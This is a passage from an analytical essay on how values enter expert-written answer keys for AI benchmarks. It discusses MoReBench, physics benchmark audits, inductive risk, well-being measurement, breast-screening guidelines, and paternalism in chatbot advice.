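Moral reasoning is a harder case because nobody expects a single right answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses to 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas concern ordinary advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked with care. Others concern what an AI agent should do when acting on its own. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120b judges whether a response meets each criterion. A response gets the top score if it meets all the criteria with positive weights and none with negative ones.

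The benchmark grades the reasoning rather than the verdict. To check that this works, its makers had experts write high-quality analyses of about 500 words for both possible conclusions to 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the rubrics did not favor either side. These scores are strikingly low for good expert work, although the scale is unclear. The published formula runs from −1 to 1, where 0.53 would be equivalent to about 77%, but the text describes a scale from 0 to 100, on which careful philosophers earned only about half the points available in rubrics written by other philosophers.

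Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes AI models look worse than they are. Models' answers had scored roughly 60% to 75%. For most cases, though, the philosophers had written only rubrics listing what a good answer should contain, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' rubric content, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68% and 72%.

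The models' rubrics also included points that the philosophers had left out. In a case about whether a music journalist should write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations, GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band could bias the decision, but not the philosophers' point that the other band members might be blameless. Across 11 models and the 100 dilemmas on which the human rubrics seemed most distinctive, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. Many of the models' extra points concern how to reason well, such as presenting both sides fairly, rather than new moral considerations. The two sides were almost even on consequences and harms.

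Their other main finding is that many of the experts' criteria were too narrow. MoReBench told its experts to write criteria that most good responses would satisfy, without tying them to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite those that broke this rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. They replaced 5,043 criteria, or 44%. One original criterion, for a dilemma about a patient who hesitates to take medication, required the response to say that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new version requires only that the response address the practical implications of refusing. After the rewriting, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

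AI models made the crucial comparisons at each step, which weakens the results considerably. GPT-oss-120b judged whether a model's rubric captured a philosopher's point. In MoReBench's own tests, GPT-oss-120b's macro-F1 against human labels was as low as 76% for some categories of response, and those tests involved judging answers, not comparing two lists. Zhu and Lazar also used a stricter, numerical measure of text similarity, and found that only 53.5% of the human points had a close match in wording and content in the models' rubrics. They acknowledge that this measure misses many paraphrases, but the true overlap could still be well below 89%.

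The results for small models are another reason for caution. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is tiny by current standards, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have considerable moral knowledge. The result could also mean that a long list of general considerations will match most rubrics if the judge is lenient. Longer lists probably helped some models, since GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the philosophers wrote about 23.

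The 44% also depends on the judge. In a separate check on 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar asked three models whether each human criterion was general enough. GPT-5.4, which they had used for the full set, was the strictest. All three models agreed in rejecting only 23.8% of the human criteria, compared with 5.8% of the criteria in AI-written rubrics. Kohli found that language models tend to make the same errors, so this gap may simply reflect a shared preference for the way language models write.

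The rise in scores also does not prove that the original criteria were unfair, because broader criteria are easier to meet and scores were almost bound to go up. One of the rewritten criteria combines two points in one, a fault that Zhu and Lazar find in the philosophers' work. It requires a response to discuss both the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating. After the rewriting, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored about the same as GPT-5.4, which suggests the benchmark had become less able to distinguish good moral reasoning from adequate reasoning.

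Still, anyone can inspect the examples, and some of the original criteria look too narrow. A thoughtful reply about medication could easily omit the therapist's "unclear path". The best way to find out how many criteria are faulty would be to have philosophers who wrote none of them judge a mixed sample, without knowing which criteria came from people and which from models.

### Why errors in the key are easier to prove in physics

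In theoretical physics, researchers have shown that some experts' answer keys were wrong and a model was right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, solved 49. It first appeared to have missed several more, but when the team went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these errors, the model's answer proved right in every case.

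Older physics benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. Of the 98 questions on which graders had rejected the model's answers, the audit found the benchmark at fault in 86 and the model at fault in eight. Without those 86 questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the audit removed questions on which the model had been losing points. This method misses any mistake that the model shares with the answer key.

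The specialists could concede because each problem had a definite answer that they could recalculate. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers that nobody could plausibly guess, so reaching the same number by two different routes is strong evidence that it is correct. If a physicist drops a minus sign, someone else can point to the line with the error, and the correction holds whether or not the physicist likes the result. When a question left a convention unspecified, the team accepted the answers that each convention produced.

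Errors in advice to the woman on the beta-blocker can be just as real but take far longer to prove. Suppose a model and a panel disagree about whether a treatment lowers the yearly risk of a major cardiovascular event from 3.6% to 3.0%, the difference found in the pooled trials. Her outcome over the next year can't settle the disagreement, because she will most likely have no such event whichever of them is right. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year, and the model would probably be obsolete by the time the results were available.

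If the model and the cardiologists disagree only about whether the protection is worth her tiredness, there is nothing to recalculate. The model might persuade the cardiologists by reminding them of the grandchildren, or by being more articulate than they are, and the revised answer key would look the same either way.

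## Value judgments inside expert consensus

A cardiologist who says that protection from a stroke is worth some tiredness is openly making a value judgment. Experts also make value judgments when they seem to be stating plain facts, and those are harder to spot in an answer key. They make one kind when they decide how much evidence is enough, and another when they use a word such as "harm" or "well-being", whose meaning depends on a view of what is good.

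### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

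The argument applies directly to people who grade chatbots. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability *q* that a reply would harm the user. Let *M* be the cost of passing a harmful reply and *F* the cost of failing a harmless one. Passing the reply has an expected cost of *qM*, and failing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, so the doctor should mark it "harmful" when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

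A doctor who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm should label a reply "harmful" if its chance of causing harm exceeds 10%. A doctor who considers the two mistakes equally bad should do so only if the chance exceeds 50%. If both put the chance at 20%, they will give opposite labels even though they agree about the facts. If nine doctors all share the nine-to-one ratio and put the chance at 20%, they will unanimously label the reply "harmful" even though each of them thinks it is probably harmless.

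In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A physician inoculating a child and a veterinarian inoculating a monkey face different consequences if the hypothesis is wrong, so no single verdict suits both. On Jeffrey's view, the nine doctors should write "20%" and let the developer set the threshold.

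Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis sufficient. Jeffrey could fairly answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer in a 2000 article, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She discussed studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and got different tumor counts. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks a false alarm, while calling it benign risks missing a danger. Those decisions are already in the data when a statistician calculates a probability from the counts. In principle, pathologists could report a probability for each slide, but a study involves far too many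 such choices to report them all that way.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful to developers, within limits. If a panel records "20%" instead of "harmful", developers can reuse its estimate with different thresholds.

### Claims with a value in their terms

Perfect evidence would eliminate inductive risk, but it would not remove the values from a mixed claim. According to Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, a hypothesis is mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (Prudential values concern what is good for the person.)

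One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test this, psychologists have to choose a measure of well-being, usually the balance of good and bad moods, satisfaction with life, or how well a person functions. The choice limits what they can find. Researchers who use life-satisfaction questionnaires can't find that someone who constantly complains is doing well, and those who measure mood can't find that a tortured artist's life is going well.

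The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep value judgments out of science. Under his approach, a researcher could say "if well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it" without endorsing that definition of well-being. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to study. Researchers can't test them all, since philosophers have also defined well-being as knowledge of God and as a meditative state. They can't adopt the community's definition either, because its members disagree.

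She thinks leaving the choice to philosophers at the start of a project wouldn't work, because value judgments keep coming up later, for instance when researchers distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. It would also waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew how institutions harmed orphans.

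These arguments show that research on well-being can't avoid values, but conditional statements can still be useful. A developer who reports a score would mislead fewer people by adding "if well-being is what this rubric assumes".

Alexandrova is most concerned about two dangers. One is imposition, where scientists use a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, where scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgment. Inattention is the accidental form of value smuggling, which means passing off a contestable value judgment as a technical or factual finding. She proposes three rules:

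1. Make the value premises explicit, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the claim holds on all the views that people seriously disagree about. If it does, nobody needs to settle the disagreement.
3. If it doesn't, have the people affected deliberate together with scholars, the researchers who take the measurements, and the officials who will use them.

The claim that the 68-year-old woman is better off on her beta-blocker fails the second check, because a hedonist and an objective list theorist could accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether she is better off. Her doctors would then have to consult her. The claim that a stroke would be bad for her passes the check, because it holds on almost any theory of well-being.

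For the third rule, Alexandrova points to a consultation on national well-being that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office asked the public whether the proposed measures gave a complete picture, and the final set combined life satisfaction and happiness with objective indicators such as life expectancy. She admits that proper deliberation is expensive and may not work. When it does work, it gives a measure legitimacy with the group, but the agreed definition may still be wrong for one of its members.

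### Defining a measure with the people it measures

In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) want the people concerned to help write the draft, whereas a consultation usually asks them to comment on one that experts have written. They compare three ways for researchers to handle a value-laden term: treat it as a technical term with no evaluative meaning, make the value judgment themselves, or share that judgment with everyone who has a stake in the result. They accept that the first can suit highly theoretical work and the second can suit findings that hold on any definition. For research close to policy, they favor sharing, because a definition of well-being can determine what help people get and on what terms.

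They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial difficulty, which wanted to know whether its work helped clients to "thrive". A first survey drew 1,550 responses from users of the charity's services. A working group then gave equal representation to people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, the charity's employees, and academics. Members of different groups interviewed one another in 23 interviews, and the academics looked for common themes, which the whole working group debated and revised. Twelve more people with experience of hardship examined the resulting theory and mostly suggested wording changes. The project used grant money to pay participants the hourly equivalent of the London living wage.

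The process produced a shared account of thriving and some possible survey questions, but no validated scale. Turn2us had found that academics' standard questionnaires didn't suit its work. Some were too burdensome for a person desperately seeking money, and others barely registered the effects of the charity's help.

Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that participation can become a formality, and that lay input may lower a measure's technical quality, a risk they think is sometimes worth taking. In health research, patients may say that an ability is crucial to their quality of life, but statisticians then drop the question about it because it lacks the right statistical properties.

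A general-purpose chatbot has too many kinds of user for a developer to repeat this process with all of them, but a developer could do it for single topics. For example, people who have had fatigue from heart drugs could help cardiologists write the criteria for a few dozen conversations about it and say how many points each criterion should be worth.

### When to start breast screening

The age at which women should start having mammograms shows how much can depend on weights when the facts are the same. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts in prevention and primary care, published estimates from computer models with its 2016 recommendation. They compare women screened every two years until the age of 74 with women never screened:

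| Per 1,000 women, over a lifetime | Start at 50 | Start at 40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths prevented | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Years of life gained | 122 | 152 | 30 |
| False alarms | 953 | 1,529 | 576 |
| Unnecessary biopsies | 146 | 213 | 67 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 19 | 21 | 2 |

An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have troubled the woman, so treating it only harms her. The 30 extra years average 11 days per woman, though nearly all go to the very few whose lives are saved.

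Now suppose two women accept every number in the table. Each says how much healthy life she would give up to avoid each harm (the weights are invented):

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm | 2 days | 14 days |
| A biopsy, in addition | 14 days | 28 days |
| An overdiagnosed cancer | 2 years | 5 years |
| All the extra harms, per 1,000 women | 9.7 years | 37.2 years |
| Years gained minus harms | +20 | −7 |

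The first woman should start at 40 and the second at 50. If her other weights stayed the same, the first woman's answer would change once she considered a false alarm as bad as losing about 15 days. Some people forget a false alarm within a week and others worry for months, so both answers are reasonable.

The task force has changed its advice twice. In 2002 it recommended screening every one or two years from the age of 40. In 2009 it recommended against routine screening for women in their forties and said that the decision to start before 50 should take the woman's own values into account. The trial evidence had hardly changed. In both years, the pooled trials showed that screening cut breast cancer deaths in this age group by 15%, and the number of women a program would have to invite to prevent one death rose only from 1,792 to 1,904. New models did make the extra false alarms easier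 to see, but the main change was in how much weight the task force gave a small benefit relative to those false alarms. After a public outcry, it dropped the words "recommends against" but left its rating of the evidence and benefit unchanged.

In 2024 the task force recommended screening every two years from age 40 for all women at average risk. This time more of the facts had changed. Diagnoses among women in their forties had been rising by about 2% a year. Newer models estimated that starting at 40 would prevent 8.2 deaths per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for starting at 50. That difference of 1.5 was up from 1 in the 2016 figures. If the years of life gained rose in proportion, from 30 to 45, even the second woman would do slightly better by starting at 40. The 2016 figures are rounded, however, so the true increase could be much smaller.

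Values also influenced the 2024 decision. The panel stressed that Black women are about 40% more likely than white women to die of breast cancer. How much a national recommendation should do about that gap is partly an ethical question. Steven Woloshin and other critics objected that no new randomized trials of women in their forties had been done since the previous recommendation. The panel therefore had to judge whether models were good enough evidence to act on, which involves inductive risk.

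Nobody can calculate exactly how much of either change came from the evidence, because the task force doesn't publish how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one death. It classifies the net benefit as "small", "moderate" or "substantial". Between 2016 and 2024, it raised its rating for women in their forties from "small" to "moderate". Although that rating sounds like a measurement, it combines an estimate of the benefits and harms with a judgment about how much each matters.

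### Where values enter an AI benchmark

AI benchmark developers make similar choices when they select cases, write criteria, assign points and set a passing score. Two benchmarks of human flourishing have enough published detail to trace these choices.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches and other faith organizations, developed the benchmark with two partners. It has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a fixed correct answer. For the others, AI models acting as experts in each dimension grade the reply with a rubric.

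Six of the dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, director of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose his core dimensions because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. He regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a dimension of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, found that active churchgoers tend to flourish more broadly. That finding doesn't support the addition, because if faith improves people's health and relationships, the benchmark already counts those benefits under health and relationships. Their other reason is that many people consider faith essential to a good life. This is better, but it is a value judgment that many others would reject.

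The rubric's positive criteria add up to 30.25 points. One point, about 3% of the total, goes to replies that embody principles "such as love, truth, human dignity, and responsible stewardship". Three other criteria, worth 12 points or 40%, measure how far the reply reflects the principles of the dimension being graded. A reply about spirituality that respectfully presented both religious and secular views could lose many of those points. A reply earns one point for disclosing assumptions and uncertainties and two for showing more compassion than a trained professional would.

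The faith dimension has a large effect on the overall score, which is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions and so penalizes a low score in any of them. OpenAI's o3 model came first with 72, but it scored only 43 on faith and would have scored 78 without that dimension. The top three models would have stayed in the same order, because all of them did badly on faith. So the decision to include faith mostly affects how far AI seems to be from supporting human flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues set the standard for good alignment at 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

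Hilliard and colleagues say that the mix of questions mainly reflects which datasets were available. More than a fifth of the questions ask whether an action is clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards "in the US as of 2020". They disclose all of this, so they aren't hiding value judgments, but someone who quoted the 72 as a measurement of how well AI serves humanity would be hiding them.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger project led from the MIT Media Lab. The project combined criteria from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, HealthBench and VERA-MH, and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. Of the 809 criteria, 460 describe something a model should do and 349 something it should avoid.

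The weighting changed the ranking. The table shows how often four of the models avoided harmful behavior:

| | Each conversation counts equally | Each benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

Neither method is neutral. Two of the source benchmarks, a Stanford list of harms and a test of risks to children, supply 183 of the 349 criteria about harm. They therefore determine 52% of the score in the first column but only 8% in the second, where a benchmark with one criterion about harm counts as much as one with 109. Second, third and fourth place are nearly tied in the second column, so the new order means little. But Luna's lead of almost three points over Sonnet disappears, although no model's behavior changed.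 A developer who cared mainly about creativity would pick a different model, GLM-5.2, which came ninth for desirable behavior overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work.

The criteria also favor a particular idea of good help. In one conversation, a simulated user was torn between a secure job and a better one far from family and friends. When the user grew frustrated with balanced advice and demanded an answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. Yet many people ask trusted friends to be that blunt. It is reasonable to protect the user's independence, but ranking it above giving the user what they asked for is a value judgment.

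The choice of cases makes failures more common, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to push for bad behavior. They warn that the failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The grades on the public website also depend on cutoffs. On a sample label, Luna gets a B- for an overall score of 0.71 and Sonnet gets a C+ for 0.69.

ImpactBench also shows why agreement about labels doesn't validate the criteria. The AI judge, which was Luna itself, matched the majority verdict of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But when experts assessed whether the sample conversations tested the criteria properly, they said yes in only 20 of 33 assessments. ImpactBench acknowledges that judging models depends on "value-based decisions" about which capabilities matter most.

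### Tests for value smuggling

Developers can look for hidden values in several ways, and each has a blind spot.

One way to check whether values shaped a consensus is to ask a different panel. If experts with the same facts but a different background or different interests give another answer, values may be the reason. The American College of Radiology, whose members read mammograms, recommends screening every year from the age of 40, twice as often as the task force advises. Greater knowledge or self-interest could also explain the difference, as with surgeons who rate surgery highly, so a different answer is only a reason to investigate. If both panels hold the same values, their agreement is little evidence that values didn't affect the answer.

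A developer can vary the weights without consulting new experts, by rescoring the replies under many sets of weights that reasonable people might hold and reporting how often the result changes. Terra avoided harmful behavior most often under both of ImpactBench's methods, so its first place is more secure than Luna's second. The advice on breast screening changed within the ordinary range of how much people mind false alarms, so no answer key should mark one starting age as simply correct. This test covers only the criteria already in the rubric, so it can't reveal that a rubric leaves out tiredness.

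The most informative test is to ask experts about facts and trade-offs separately. Suppose nine cardiologists unanimously mark "continue the drug" as correct for a woman with severe fatigue. The developer then asks each of them how many major cardiovascular events the drug would prevent in a year among 1,000 women like her, and how many it would have to prevent to be worth that much fatigue. Suppose their forecasts range from three to six, and all nine say that preventing one event would be enough. A group of patients who accept the same forecasts might all say that the drug would have to prevent 50, and so unanimously choose to stop or change it.

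The cardiologists' original labels would have had perfect inter-rater reliability, but that agreement depended on a threshold nobody had asked them about. It also concealed some disagreement about the forecast, since a drug that prevents six events is twice as effective as one that prevents three. High agreement can therefore hide a shared value, whereas the three psychiatrists' different outlooks at least showed up as disagreement.

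Asking factual and value questions separately works less well when a term mixes fact and value. If a developer asks how many users a reply would "harm", the experts need a definition of harm before they can forecast the number. The developer can instead ask about more concrete outcomes, such as how many users would stop their medication without telling a doctor.

The people affected can check for values that experts don't notice. They should see the rubric's criteria and points as well as the finished replies, since a reply can look sensible even when the rubric leaves out what matters most to them. They also need the facts before they judge, so that nobody mistakes a false belief for an unusual value.

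### Expert values and paternalism

Finding a value judgment in an answer key doesn't show that the judgment should be removed. Roughly 70% of the consensus criteria in HealthBench appear to be normative, so removing every value judgment would eliminate most of them. There are also serious arguments in defense of experts' values.

Experts have thought about these trade-offs for longer than most users have. A cardiologist has seen what strokes do and has treated patients worn out by their drugs, whereas the woman has experienced only the tiredness. Alexandrova's point about orphans supports this argument, because people who know the consequences of a choice are often better at judging what matters in it. But treating patients is different from being one, and emergency staff badly misjudged how people with spinal injuries would rate their lives.

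Doctors and therapists also have a professional duty to put the patient's interest first, and licensing boards can discipline them if they don't. A company that sells a chatbot has no equivalent duty and may profit when users feel flattered and keep talking. If we removed experts' values from the answer key, the company's values or the user's approval in the moment would probably replace them. I think this is the strongest practical argument for using experts, although it supports using them to check companies more than to judge what a particular user should want.

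Some users also need protection. A person in a suicidal crisis may ask for things that would horrify them a week later. A rubric that rewarded an AI for complying would be indefensible, and clinicians are the obvious people to write a better one.

The main objection is that this is paternalism, interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel a competent adult. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later distinguished soft paternalism, which stops people only when their choice isn't really voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides even informed and voluntary choices. Protecting a person in a suicidal crisis is usually soft paternalism, while deciding for a clear-headed woman how much fatigue she should accept would be hard paternalism.

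The patient is free to ignore a chatbot's advice, but that defends the cardiologists only if the chatbot tells her that it is weighing strokes more heavily than tiredness. If it presents the result as a medical fact, she can't reject the value judgment because she doesn't know anyone has made one. Daniel Haybron and Alexandrova use the term "inattentive paternalism" for policies that impose values on people in this unnoticed way. The problem is worse when a developer trains a model on a single answer key, because the model gives the same priorities to millions of people, while a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor.

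Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people are so prone to errors of reasoning that the state may sometimes force them to act in their own interest, for instance by banning cigarettes. Her argument concerns people who choose bad means to their own goals. It could justify pressing the woman not to stop her drug suddenly, since she presumably doesn't want a heart attack, but not replacing her goals with a cardiologist's.

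Developers should also avoid treating every vulnerable user as unable to decide. A person with heavy debts and a chronic illness has more to lose from bad advice, so a rubric can reasonably require more caution and more questions. But the debts don't make that person less able to say what matters to them. Experts have good reason to require that a reply to the woman on the beta-blocker warn her against stopping on her own and mention that other drugs exist, but not to deduct points if, once she knows this, the chatbot helps her ask her doctor for a treatment that protects her slightly less and lets her visit her grandchildren.
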